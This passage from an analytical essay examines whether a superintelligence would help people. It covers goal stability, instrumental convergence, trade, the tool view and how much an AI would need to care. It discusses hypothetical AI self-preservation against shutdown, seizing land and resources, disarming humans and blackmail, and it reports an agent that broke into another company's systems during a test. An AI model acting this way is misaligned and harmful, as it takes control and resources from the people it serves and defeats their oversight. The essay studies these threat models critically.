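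The argument depends on the third step, where the system uses its old goal to judge the new one. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent system couldn't see that, by some more fundamental standard, preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a system that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a final goal can be stable, which is part of the theory he was defending.

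The argument therefore shows what a system would do if one final goal governed all its choices, including choices about its goals, but not that the systems people build will be like that. It also applies only to changes that a system makes deliberately. The system's goals could still change if developers retrained it or if it made an error while rewriting its own code.

### When changing a goal pays

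Sometimes the best way to achieve a goal is to give it up. Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Social signalling: others may refuse to deal with an agent they don't trust. If they can inspect its goals, it may gain by making the keeping of its promises a final goal.
- Social preferences: others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may want to please them or to frustrate them.
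- Preferences about its own goals: the agent may want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion.
- Storage costs: if part of a complicated goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete that part.

Häggström gives an extreme example of how other agents' preferences could change an AI's goal. A more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maximiser's source code, kidnaps it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this choice follows from the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently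 not from functional decision theory, a newer, more controversial theory intended partly to protect agents from blackmail.

People could do the same only if they could read a superintelligence's goals and had enough power over it to make such threats and promises. Other AI systems might be better able to do this. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that AI systems in fierce competition might even converge on nearly the same goals, the ones that work best for influencing one another. They add that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about risk. Goals that help a system bargain with its rivals needn't include solving human problems.

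A system that wanted to become compassionate would come closest to what the optimist hopes for, and designers who didn't know how to specify compassion might build one. But they would have to give it that desire, because a system that wanted only paperclips wouldn't want to become compassionate. A system's goals could even get worse if it rarely dealt with people and, to save storage space, deleted the part of its goals that concerned them.

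In all four situations, the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change. Dung therefore argues that a superintelligence that wants paperclips would normally have no motive to want anything else, though he agrees that it would probably be able to reconsider its goal.

Dung also explains that to refute the orthogonality thesis, an opponent would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. If so, a system that learned those abilities would already have the goals and wouldn't need a motive to adopt them.

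### Learning ethics along with everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as the harm an action would do. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove ethical sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, but an optimist would be content if systems that learned to be very intelligent usually learned to be good as well.

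Much of the evidence for the proposal comes from child development. Infants depend on the people around them, so they have to learn to predict what those people will do. They gradually learn that other people's desires and beliefs differ from their own, which they also need to know to understand that they have hurt someone. They have to trust people before they have evidence that anyone deserves it, or they would never get the evidence. By their second year, they will help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward, and at three or four they will resist an adult's rule that they consider harmful or unfair. Brain imaging suggests that adults' ethical judgements rely heavily on a network of brain regions also involved in memory, imagining the future and working out what other people are thinking.

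This is decent evidence that ethical judgement uses general abilities, but Railton's proposal also requires ethical concern to come with those abilities. A con artist has to understand his victim's hopes and fears as well as a nurse understands her patient's. On Railton's account, a machine that empathises without human feelings must be good at modelling other people's states and able to "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. A superintelligence would certainly be good at the modelling, but giving intrinsic weight to people's goals is a motive rather than an ability.

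Children also seem to have a motive when they learn, since Railton describes a general disposition to cooperate that is active from the first weeks of life. Machines would need something similar, and he suggests equipping them with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he has since left open whether artificial systems could develop as children do.

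Railton uses psychopathy as an example of what happens when ethical sensitivity is missing. He cites research in which psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This would make sense if people needed ethical sensitivity to fully develop general intelligence. But he calls the evidence only "suggestive", and it may be weaker than that.

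The association could have other causes. Children who can't control their impulses may find it hard to learn both to plan ahead and to consider other people, or a difference in the brain could impair each ability separately. The results may also depend on which people are studied. Of the two 2018 papers that Railton cites on psychopathy and general mental ability, Olderbak and colleagues studied psychopathic men, and Kavish and colleagues studied adolescents in hospital. Psychopaths who plan well are probably less likely to end up in hospitals and prisons, so researchers who recruit there will tend to miss them. Even a perfect study of psychopaths would concern human brains, and an AI system could lack concern for others without having psychopaths' problems with attention or impulse control.

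Railton also discusses an apparent counterexample: people with Machiavellian personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that it is easier to exploit a community that gathers knowledge than to build and sustain one. Machiavellians are more likely to play selfishly in experiments that test trust, and the communities that work together best are the ones that depart furthest from this strategy. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn much faster if they pooled their driving data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

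But cars with the same owner could share data without caring about pedestrians. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser could trust one another completely, because they would all want the same thing. They might build an excellent research community with no concern for anyone outside it.

### Whether the link between values and intelligence carries over to AI

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that organisms' intelligence is closely tied to their needs, and that any intelligence needs values to work at all. An animal with an inborn dislike of bitterness spits out a bitter berry, so it doesn't have to risk death to learn that the berry is poisonous. Values also determine what an animal notices, and the paper argues that without this filter, an intelligent system would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns faces about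 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, more than any computer could ever check.

The paper itself explains that the biological part of the argument doesn't apply to trained systems. Natural selection gave organisms a drive to survive and, at the most basic level, made them selfish. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such drive. In the paper's terms, they have "acquired preferences" from human writing and feedback but no "inherent values", and they get their goals from their users. The paper concludes that they won't want to dominate humanity, but the same reasoning implies that they won't want to cure malaria until somebody asks them to.

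The claim about filters applies better to language models, which learn what people consider relevant and acceptable as they learn facts from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them. It argues that a language model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible answer.

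But even if every intelligent system needs a filter, the filter needn't select for what is good for people. Chess programs beat the best humans by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win, rather than by checking 10⁸⁸ sequences. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need to judge what matters for making paperclips. It might have to learn what people value in order to predict them, but it could do that without sharing their values.

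Human writing also contains many bad ideas that are plausible. The paper itself warns that an AI system trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and says developers should train systems not to do this. A preference for plausible answers might keep a system from turning people into paperclips, but it wouldn't rule out ordinary human wrongdoing.

### Systems with many goals

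People do revise their goals, so anyone who expects a superintelligence not to has to explain why it would be different. One of Dung's two replies is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives. People don't reconsider whether to eat or breathe, and making paperclips might be as basic for an AI system. But if food and oxygen are people's final goals, loving one's children is only an instrumental goal. People could then change nearly everything they live for without changing their final goals, and the same might be true of an AI system.

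Dung also replies that many current AI systems get their goals from something other than their own reasoning. Developers choose a reward function, and training makes the system score better on it. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely, and becoming more skilful didn't lead them to question whether this was worth doing. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence with whatever reward function they chose. His reply also assumes that the reward function determines what the system wants, but a system trained to paint barns red may want something other than red barns.

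Häggström instead argues that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want. A paperclip maximiser has one clear goal and lets nothing distract it. He compares it to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. But many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, so they have conflicting goals too.

Bostrom agrees that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, but he thinks they sometimes change the goals themselves. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, perhaps because they already wanted to become a person who cares about someone in that way. He adds that human goals can be inconsistent, and that some people might want to change theirs for that reason.

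If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right about language models, they are more like people than like the planner in this respect. It describes their values as numerous, context-dependent and sometimes in conflict, with no single formula that ranks every outcome. The argument for keeping one's goals is much weaker for such a system, because it has no single rule for scoring the result of a change, and some of its values may favour the change.

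Having many goals isn't enough to make a system change them. If it has a fixed formula for weighing them against one another, it can use the formula to score any proposed change, and it will normally keep the formula. It has a reason to change if its preferences conflict. Suppose a system would rather work on malaria than on car paint, rather on car paint than on digits of pi, and rather on digits of pi than on malaria. On reflection it notices that these preferences go round in a circle, so it has to reverse at least one of them. If it reverses only one, there are three possible results:

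| Preference it reverses | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Malaria over car paint | Car paint, digits of pi, malaria |
| Car paint over digits of pi | Digits of pi, malaria, car paint |
| Digits of pi over malaria | Malaria, car paint, digits of pi |

The system must change to become consistent, but other changes would work just as well as putting malaria first. Its choice will depend on what else it cares about. If it already cares about sick people, it might notice that it has been neglecting patients in poor countries and decide to help them too. If it doesn't, it could become consistent without helping anyone. Reflection can therefore extend a system's existing concern for people, but it is much harder to see how it would create that concern.

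Reflection might also lead to conclusions that people would hate. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might come to agree. They don't advocate this view, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

Häggström, drawing on comments from Armstrong, pictures a system's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could end almost anywhere. If there is one true morality and every superintelligence would discover and follow it, all paths end at the same point. There may also be a moderate number of end points, some better for people than others. Designers would then have to choose initial goals that would lead the system, through reflection, to a good end point. They couldn't rely on goal preservation to keep it benevolent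 in the meantime, because the reasoning that lets a system abandon bad goals may also lead it to abandon good ones.

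## Whether helping people would serve its own goals

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still help them if doing so served its own goals. The lawyer Prashant Bhushan is one of the few optimists who ask directly where the motive would come from. In *Why artificial superintelligence may be humanity's best hope*, an essay for the Indian news site The Wire, he complains that Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* doesn't go deeply into why a superintelligence would want to solve our problems. He gives two reasons of his own, either of which could be true without the other. He argues that solving problems is what intelligence does, and that an unstable human society would endanger the machine as well.

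### Intelligence as a drive to solve problems

Bhushan begins by tracing people's goals to their feelings. Someone may want money to buy a comfortable chair, and want the chair because of how it would make him feel. A superintelligence would have no feelings, so Bhushan thinks its goals would come from intelligence itself. Since "the purpose of intelligence is to solve problems", a pure intelligence would aim to solve whatever problems it came across.

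The argument moves from an ability to a motive through the word "purpose". The purpose of a tin opener is to open tins, because people make it and use it for that, but it has no motive to open them. People value intelligence because it solves problems, and animals may have evolved it for the same reason. We can infer from this what an intelligent system can do, but not which problems it would want to solve. The chemist who prefers car paint solves difficult problems every day but doesn't work on malaria.

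Bhushan also expects a superintelligence to ask why it should keep any goal its designers gave it. It could ask the same about solving problems. If only a feeling can end this questioning, the system would never stop, because it has no feelings. If the questioning can end without a feeling, the system could settle on calculating digits of pi instead of solving problems.

Even a system driven to solve problems would need a way to choose among them. A situation is a problem only for someone who wants it to be different, as a malaria patient wants to be well. Mathematics alone could keep the system busy forever, and Bhushan himself expects it to work on the laws of physics and the search for life on other planets. A drive to solve problems also doesn't favour humane solutions, since permanently sedating a patient would stop her complaints of pain just as curing her would.

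### Human instability as a threat to the machine

Bhushan's other argument does supply a motive. A superintelligence would want to survive, he writes, and war and climate change threaten the planet it runs on. It would therefore first take weapons away from people. He thinks only a fair society can be stable, so the superintelligence would then create one in which people's desires no longer clashed, using laws and education to make people less selfish. People in this society would also stop damaging the climate.

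The machine could stop after disarming people, because their poverty and illness would then not endanger it. A prison governor who wants to prevent riots can improve the food or keep the prisoners in their cells, and either could serve his goal. Unfair societies can also last. Slave-owning societies survived for centuries, even though their rulers had nothing like a superintelligence's means of watching people. Malaria doesn't threaten the machine, and it might respond to climate change by protecting its cooling water and its coastal data centres while droughts ruined farmers.

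Bhushan accepts that the machine might eliminate humans "if, and only if" it saw no other solution to the instability they cause. Otherwise, he thinks, it would not want to destroy "an evolutionary wonder of nature". But a machine that cared only about its safety would have no such reluctance, so he has implicitly given it another final goal, admiration for complex organisms. He also argues that nobody could switch a superintelligence off, because it would have backups and even its own internet. But a more secure machine would have less to fear from human folly, and so less reason to reform anyone.

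### Keeping humanity because it is interesting

Elon Musk has suggested curiosity as a motive, which doesn't depend on people being dangerous. In a talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and that his company xAI would try to build it. According to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, Musk thinks a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

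Musk made a longer version of the argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. By then Musk thought it foolish to assume that people could control AI once it far exceeded them. He hoped instead to give it values that would spread intelligence through the universe. He treats humanity's survival and expansion as a corollary of xAI's mission to understand the universe, because he thinks a curious AI would want to know "where will humanity go?" He also said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, which suggests that curiosity alone would not be enough.

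Mowshowitz replies that the easiest way for the AI to find out where humanity is going would be for humanity to go nowhere. He also objects to the comparison with rocks. People may well be more interesting than asteroids, but they would have to be more interesting than everything else a superintelligence could do with the matter and energy they use. Musk says that robots would be less interesting because they are all the same, but Mowshowitz answers that the AI could make varied robots.

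Even if humanity did win this comparison, a superintelligence might not want to help, since people can find a disease interesting without wanting to cure it. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama to learn how the untreated disease progressed, and it withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. Shin recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

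One could answer that a curious observer would learn most by leaving people alone, because experiments would change the people it was studying. This is probably the best defence of Musk's claim that people would survive. But an observer who didn't want to disturb human history would have to let people die of malaria. It also might not need all eight billion people, since pollsters learn a good deal about a country by surveying a thousand.

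Curiosity could still help people by accident. A system that studied the malaria parasite out of interest might discover its weak points, and if it told people what it had found, they could develop a drug themselves. Human science often works like this. But scientists publish partly because they want recognition and need jobs, and a superintelligence might want neither. Musk mainly offers curiosity as a reason to think AI would let people live, and he doesn't claim that it would lead AI to cure their diseases.

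### What almost any agent would want

Bostrom also tries to predict a superintelligence's behavior without knowing its final goal, and his conclusion is less optimistic. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares such agents to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel.

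Bostrom's list does not include helping people, but it does include acquiring resources, which could easily harm them. With advanced technology, a system could use matter and energy for almost any purpose. A system that calculates pi could turn them into faster computers, backups and defences. Even a modest goal might not limit how much a system would use. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if using the resources had no downside and it had no better use for them.

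People need farmland, fresh water and sunlight, and a system that wanted more resources might take all three. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom concludes that an agent interested only in pi would often have reason to eliminate such threats. He and Bhushan both assume that people could endanger the machine, but they expect it to respond in very different ways.

A benevolent system would want resources too, because it could cure more patients with a thousand laboratories than with one. A system that seeks power is therefore not necessarily hostile, but the thesis implies that a system with no concern for people would have a reason to take resources that people need.

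### How much the thesis predicts

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis move too quickly between three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the last claim supports the prediction of catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

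In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. Both examples show that an agent can want power and leave others unharmed, but they rely on the agent already having some concern for others. A system that wanted only digits of pi would have no such concern.

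Thorstad also criticises a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is supposed to show that most goals favour keeping one's options open. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and will stay in the one it values most. If we shuffle its values among the states at random, being switched off gets the highest value only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

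Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 97 states and the outside world has three, randomly assigning values to the states puts the highest value in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. So either we can make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a clever agent will notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case counting states was never a good guide.

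He also doubts that shuffled values tell us much about an actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Each additional crime he could commit against her adds to the number of shuffles in which he would prefer a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and reasoning, not from a random draw. This seems right, so the theorem can't replace evidence about how AI systems acquire their values.

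In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals would be random. He imagines one called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and finds that she would be more likely than chance to make three kinds of choices: those that leave less to luck, those that give her more choices later, and, at least in many simple cases, those that preserve her present desires.

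To see how the last of these works, suppose Sia must accept one of ten prizes. She sees one a day, in an order she knows, and can take it or wait for the next. If her desires are random, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times out of ten she waits. But wanting more choices later can conflict with staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can leave safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and survivors get to choose again. Leaving gives her no further choices, so the preference for more choices makes her more likely to play.

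Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

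Random desires would still be alarming. Gallow shows that if Sia chooses among *n* actions, and may care about the actions themselves as well as their results, each action has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one she prefers. If her options are to help people, to ignore them or to take their land, there is at least a 25 per cent chance that she prefers to take their land. Nobody would fly with a pilot who had that chance of preferring to crash. The minimum falls quickly as the number of options grows, to about one in a thousand for eleven.

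Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about or make more or less probable. If one situation lets an agent do everything it could do in another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's abilities in this way.

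Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and the prediction often fails in those cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will choose the first power, because the second would leave a one in six chance of the bad outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, because it prefers a half chance of getting that outcome to a third. Neither power is simply greater, so we can't tell which an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals.

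Tarsney argues that this matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with nearly any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. The instrumental convergence thesis is therefore most informative about the kind of system that utopian accounts describe, one that far surpasses everyone else. It may not be very informative about a world of many rivals, where none can hope for absolute power.

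Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, each of them can get any pizza they like. But people and a pi-calculating machine would disagree about what to do with the farmland.

These criticisms suggest that catastrophe is less likely than it would be if nearly every superintelligence had to seek total power. They give much less support to the hope that a superintelligence would help people. If Gallow is right, a system that calculates pi may never take anyone's land, but it still won't try to cure malaria.

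### What a machine could gain from trade

A machine could buy what it wants from people instead of taking it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that some people see the theory of comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AI systems. According to the theory, usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

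Suppose a machine needs both computer chips and medicines, perhaps because it still employs people who fall ill. In an hour, it can make 100 medicines or 1,000 chips, and a person can make one medicine or two chips.

| | Medicines per hour | Chips per hour | Chips given up for each medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The machine is far better at both jobs, but it gives up ten chips for each medicine it makes, while the person gives up only two. If she makes a medicine and trades it to the machine for six chips, she has four more chips than if she had made chips herself, and the machine saves four. Any trade at between two and ten chips per medicine leaves both better off.

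The machine gains most at the lowest price, where it saves eight chips for each hour she works. It can make eight chips by itself in about 29 seconds. It would gain nothing from her if it had no use for medicines, and the gains could also disappear if it got better at making them. If it made 500 medicines an hour, it would give up only two chips for each, the same as she does, and would have no reason to trade.

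The gains from trade may also be too small for the person to live on. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory shows that both sides benefit, but not how they divide the benefits. In this example, she can't earn more than ten chips an hour. If her food and shelter cost twelve, she starves, even though every trade leaves her better off. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore argues that people would need some other protection. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful, arguing that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were by cars, because people and AI systems aren't perfect substitutes and can specialise. But it accepts that nothing guarantees high wages.

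So far the machine could only trade with the person or leave her alone. But she needs land to live on, and the machine might want it. Suppose it could use the land to make another 50 chips an hour. If it took the land, it would lose her as a trading partner, and with her at most eight chips an hour, so it would still be at least 42 chips an hour better off. It could instead force her to make medicines without giving her anything in return, but that would save it at most ten chips an hour, so taking the land would be more profitable.

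*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that Ricardo's law didn't guarantee that Europeans would get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the trade argument, concedes that it can fail if people and AI systems compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

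### Law, dependence and force

The machine would leave the land alone if the penalty for taking it exceeded the gain. If a court would fine it more than 42 chips for every hour it held the land, it would do better to trade. If the court caught it only half the time, the fine would have to exceed 84 chips. The person would also benefit more from a law that protected her property than from comparative advantage. She could rent the land to the machine for up to 50 chips an hour, while her work would never earn her more than ten. She would still need somewhere to live and someone to sell her food, and someone would have to be able to enforce the law against a superintelligence.

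The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* that a selfish machine might not take everything people have, even if nobody could punish it. People would produce little afterwards, so a patient machine would prefer to tax them. Suppose it can take goods worth 100 today and 10 in every later year, or collect 40 in tax every year. The tax brings in 60 less today but 30 more in each later year, so the machine will choose it if it cares enough about the future. In Thompson's model, this means valuing next year's income at two thirds or more of this year's. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

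Until the machine paid them in advance, people could also produce only what they need to survive, leaving it almost nothing to steal. If there were several superintelligences, people might move away from the greediest. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome is possible only if the machine is impatient and people can neither punish nor escape it.

All these protections except punishment rely on the machine wanting what people produce. Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that it would, because a superintelligence might have better things to do than make zinc. But in the land example, the machine makes 50 chips an hour once it has the land, and it could never collect more than ten by taxing the person's work. A patient machine is worse for her, because it cares more about the chips the land will yield in the future. Refusing to work wouldn't protect her either, since the machine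 doesn't need her labor to use the land.

The result would change again if the machine depended on her for something worth more than 50 chips an hour, such as repairing its power station. It would then have good reason to keep her healthy. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence that enslaved people would provide healthcare, food and education if this increased what it could extract from them over time. Self-interest could then lead to a malaria cure, at least for workers in places where malaria is common. But it would give the machine no reason to treat people who were too old or too ill to be worth employing.

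People could also threaten to fight. If defending the land would lose the machine more than 42 chips an hour, it would leave the land alone. But the threat would give it a reason to take away their weapons, which Bhushan expects it to do first. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop as soon as something else benefits it more. Here, that could be a robot that repairs the power station for less than 50 chips an hour.

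## Obeying people, caring about people and being morally good

Most optimists expect a superintelligence to help people even when it gains nothing by doing so, but they often confuse three kinds of system. An obedient system does what people tell it to do. A caring system has the good of humans as a final goal. A morally good system does what is right, whoever benefits. If nobody mentioned malaria, the obedient system would do nothing about it. The caring system would start looking for a cure, and so would the morally good one, unless it found something more important to do.

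The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". He later writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could answer, without contradiction, that the tutor will act like a compassionate person but feel nothing. But then the tutor is patient only because the people who build and sell it want it to be, and they could also sell one that isn't patient.

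### AI as a tool

In an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He thinks expecting it to decide to kill humanity is a category error, because only living things have motives, and AI won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

On this view, a superintelligence doesn't need to want to cure diseases, because people want to cure them and will use the machine to do it. The question is then what motivates its owners and users. Andreessen relies mostly on markets to motivate them. He argues that if machines replaced all human labour, competition would push the prices of existing goods down to almost nothing, and consumers would be far better off.

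Markets do often work like this, but only when patients have money. In the 1990s the manufacturer of eflornithine, an effective drug for sleeping sickness, stopped making it because the patients, mostly poor people in central Africa, couldn't pay enough. Production resumed in 2001, after campaigners put pressure on the company and another firm began selling the same substance in a cream against facial hair. If superintelligence made drugs very cheap, a charity could buy them for everyone, but somebody would still have to ask the machine to work on sleeping sickness.

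The owners are mostly companies. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford University finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and argues that teachers, local residents and others whom AI affects should have more say. The users include people with very different aims. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI than of people who use it to oppress and kill others. Andreessen expects AI advisers to reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. Jacobs objects that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. If the system is obedient, either of them could be right, depending on what the commander wants.

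*Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) takes its headline from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's statement of the tool view. If she is right, forecasting what AI will do for the sick means forecasting what people will do for them. People's record of helping the sick is mixed. They eradicated smallpox, but malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although a bed net costs only a few dollars. Superintelligence would make helping much cheaper, so people who now care a little might do a lot more, even though it wouldn't make them care more.

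Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, holds a more cautious version of the tool view. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wants a "subordinate, controllable AI". Andreessen thinks people will control AI because it is a machine, but Suleyman thinks they will have to work at it. He asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026) adds that people must avoid building systems that can adapt their own purposes, which assumes that machines can have purposes.

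Suleyman proposes building systems for particular fields and limiting their autonomy. His example is a diagnostic system from Microsoft, which solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published medical cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. This is the most convincing form of the tool view. A system that only diagnoses needs hardly any motive, because a doctor brings it a case and decides what to do with the answer. But it can't do the work of the "virtual biologist" in Amodei's forecast, which invents methods and runs a research programme for years. As people hand over more of the work, the result depends more on what the system does without instructions.

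Suleyman also promises that humanist superintelligence will always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". That promise is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knows how to guarantee control, unless the systems stay narrow enough not to need such research.

### Machines without drives

To support the tool view, Andreessen argues, like some guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, that AI has no drive to harm anyone because it didn't evolve. By the same reasoning, it has no drive to help anyone either. This doesn't undermine Andreessen's forecast as long as he assumes that people supply the motive. But an optimist who uses the argument to dismiss the dangers can't also expect the machine to be kind.

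To obey, an agent also needs something like a drive. A toaster only has to heat up when someone presses a lever, but a system told to find a malaria cure must choose thousands of steps over several months, drop the ones that fail and keep going. Whatever makes it do this is a motive, whether or not the system has feelings.

Events in July 2026 showed why an AI's lack of feelings is not very reassuring. OpenAI reported that during a security test one of its agents had autonomously accessed the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026), a newspaper editorial, argued that the agent had behaved exactly as people designed it to. If so, a system with no free will still broke into another company. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, warns against assuming that because a human wouldn't go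 to such lengths for a test, an AI won't either. A person would get bored or worry about the police, but a machine without human drives might do neither.

Machines could also acquire drives without anyone intending it. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) agrees that machines lack human emotions, but points out that organisms evolved to survive without needing a conscious desire to. An unfeeling AI system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself in the same way. As long as people select AI systems, helpfulness should spread too, because customers drop the unhelpful ones. But if systems competed mainly with one another, those that spent resources on sick people would be at a disadvantage.

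### How much a system would have to care

A system that cares about people doesn't have to wait for instructions, and some people think it would need to care only very slightly to keep them alive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended a version of this view in 2023, in an exchange with Nate Soares on LessWrong. That year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, but the chance that most people would die because of one at only 11 per cent. This was partly because a system that could use the energy and matter of many stars might need less than a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive. Humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thought it plausible that AI systems would too. He still thought many people might die in the struggle for control.

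Soares doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would satisfy their preferences. He wrote that he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could instead give the fish richer lives in which they learned the meaning of friendship. He does care about fish in a way, but they would not get what they want. An AI might likewise use a trillionth of its resources to turn people into something it liked better.

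People's treatment of dogs supports Soares. Pug breeders are fond of pugs, but they have bred them with such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Christiano's hope depends on the system having a particular kind of concern, respect for what existing creatures want. People show some of this respect towards animals, mixed with many other feelings, so his hope has some basis, but it is less certain than the tiny amount of resources required makes it seem.

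Yudkowsky made a different reply in 2024, in an essay arguing that superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight. He was answering people who point out how big the solar system is. A superintelligence that wanted energy might surround the Sun with solar panels, and these people expect it to leave a gap for Earth because the gap would cost so little. The share of sunlight that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

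πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

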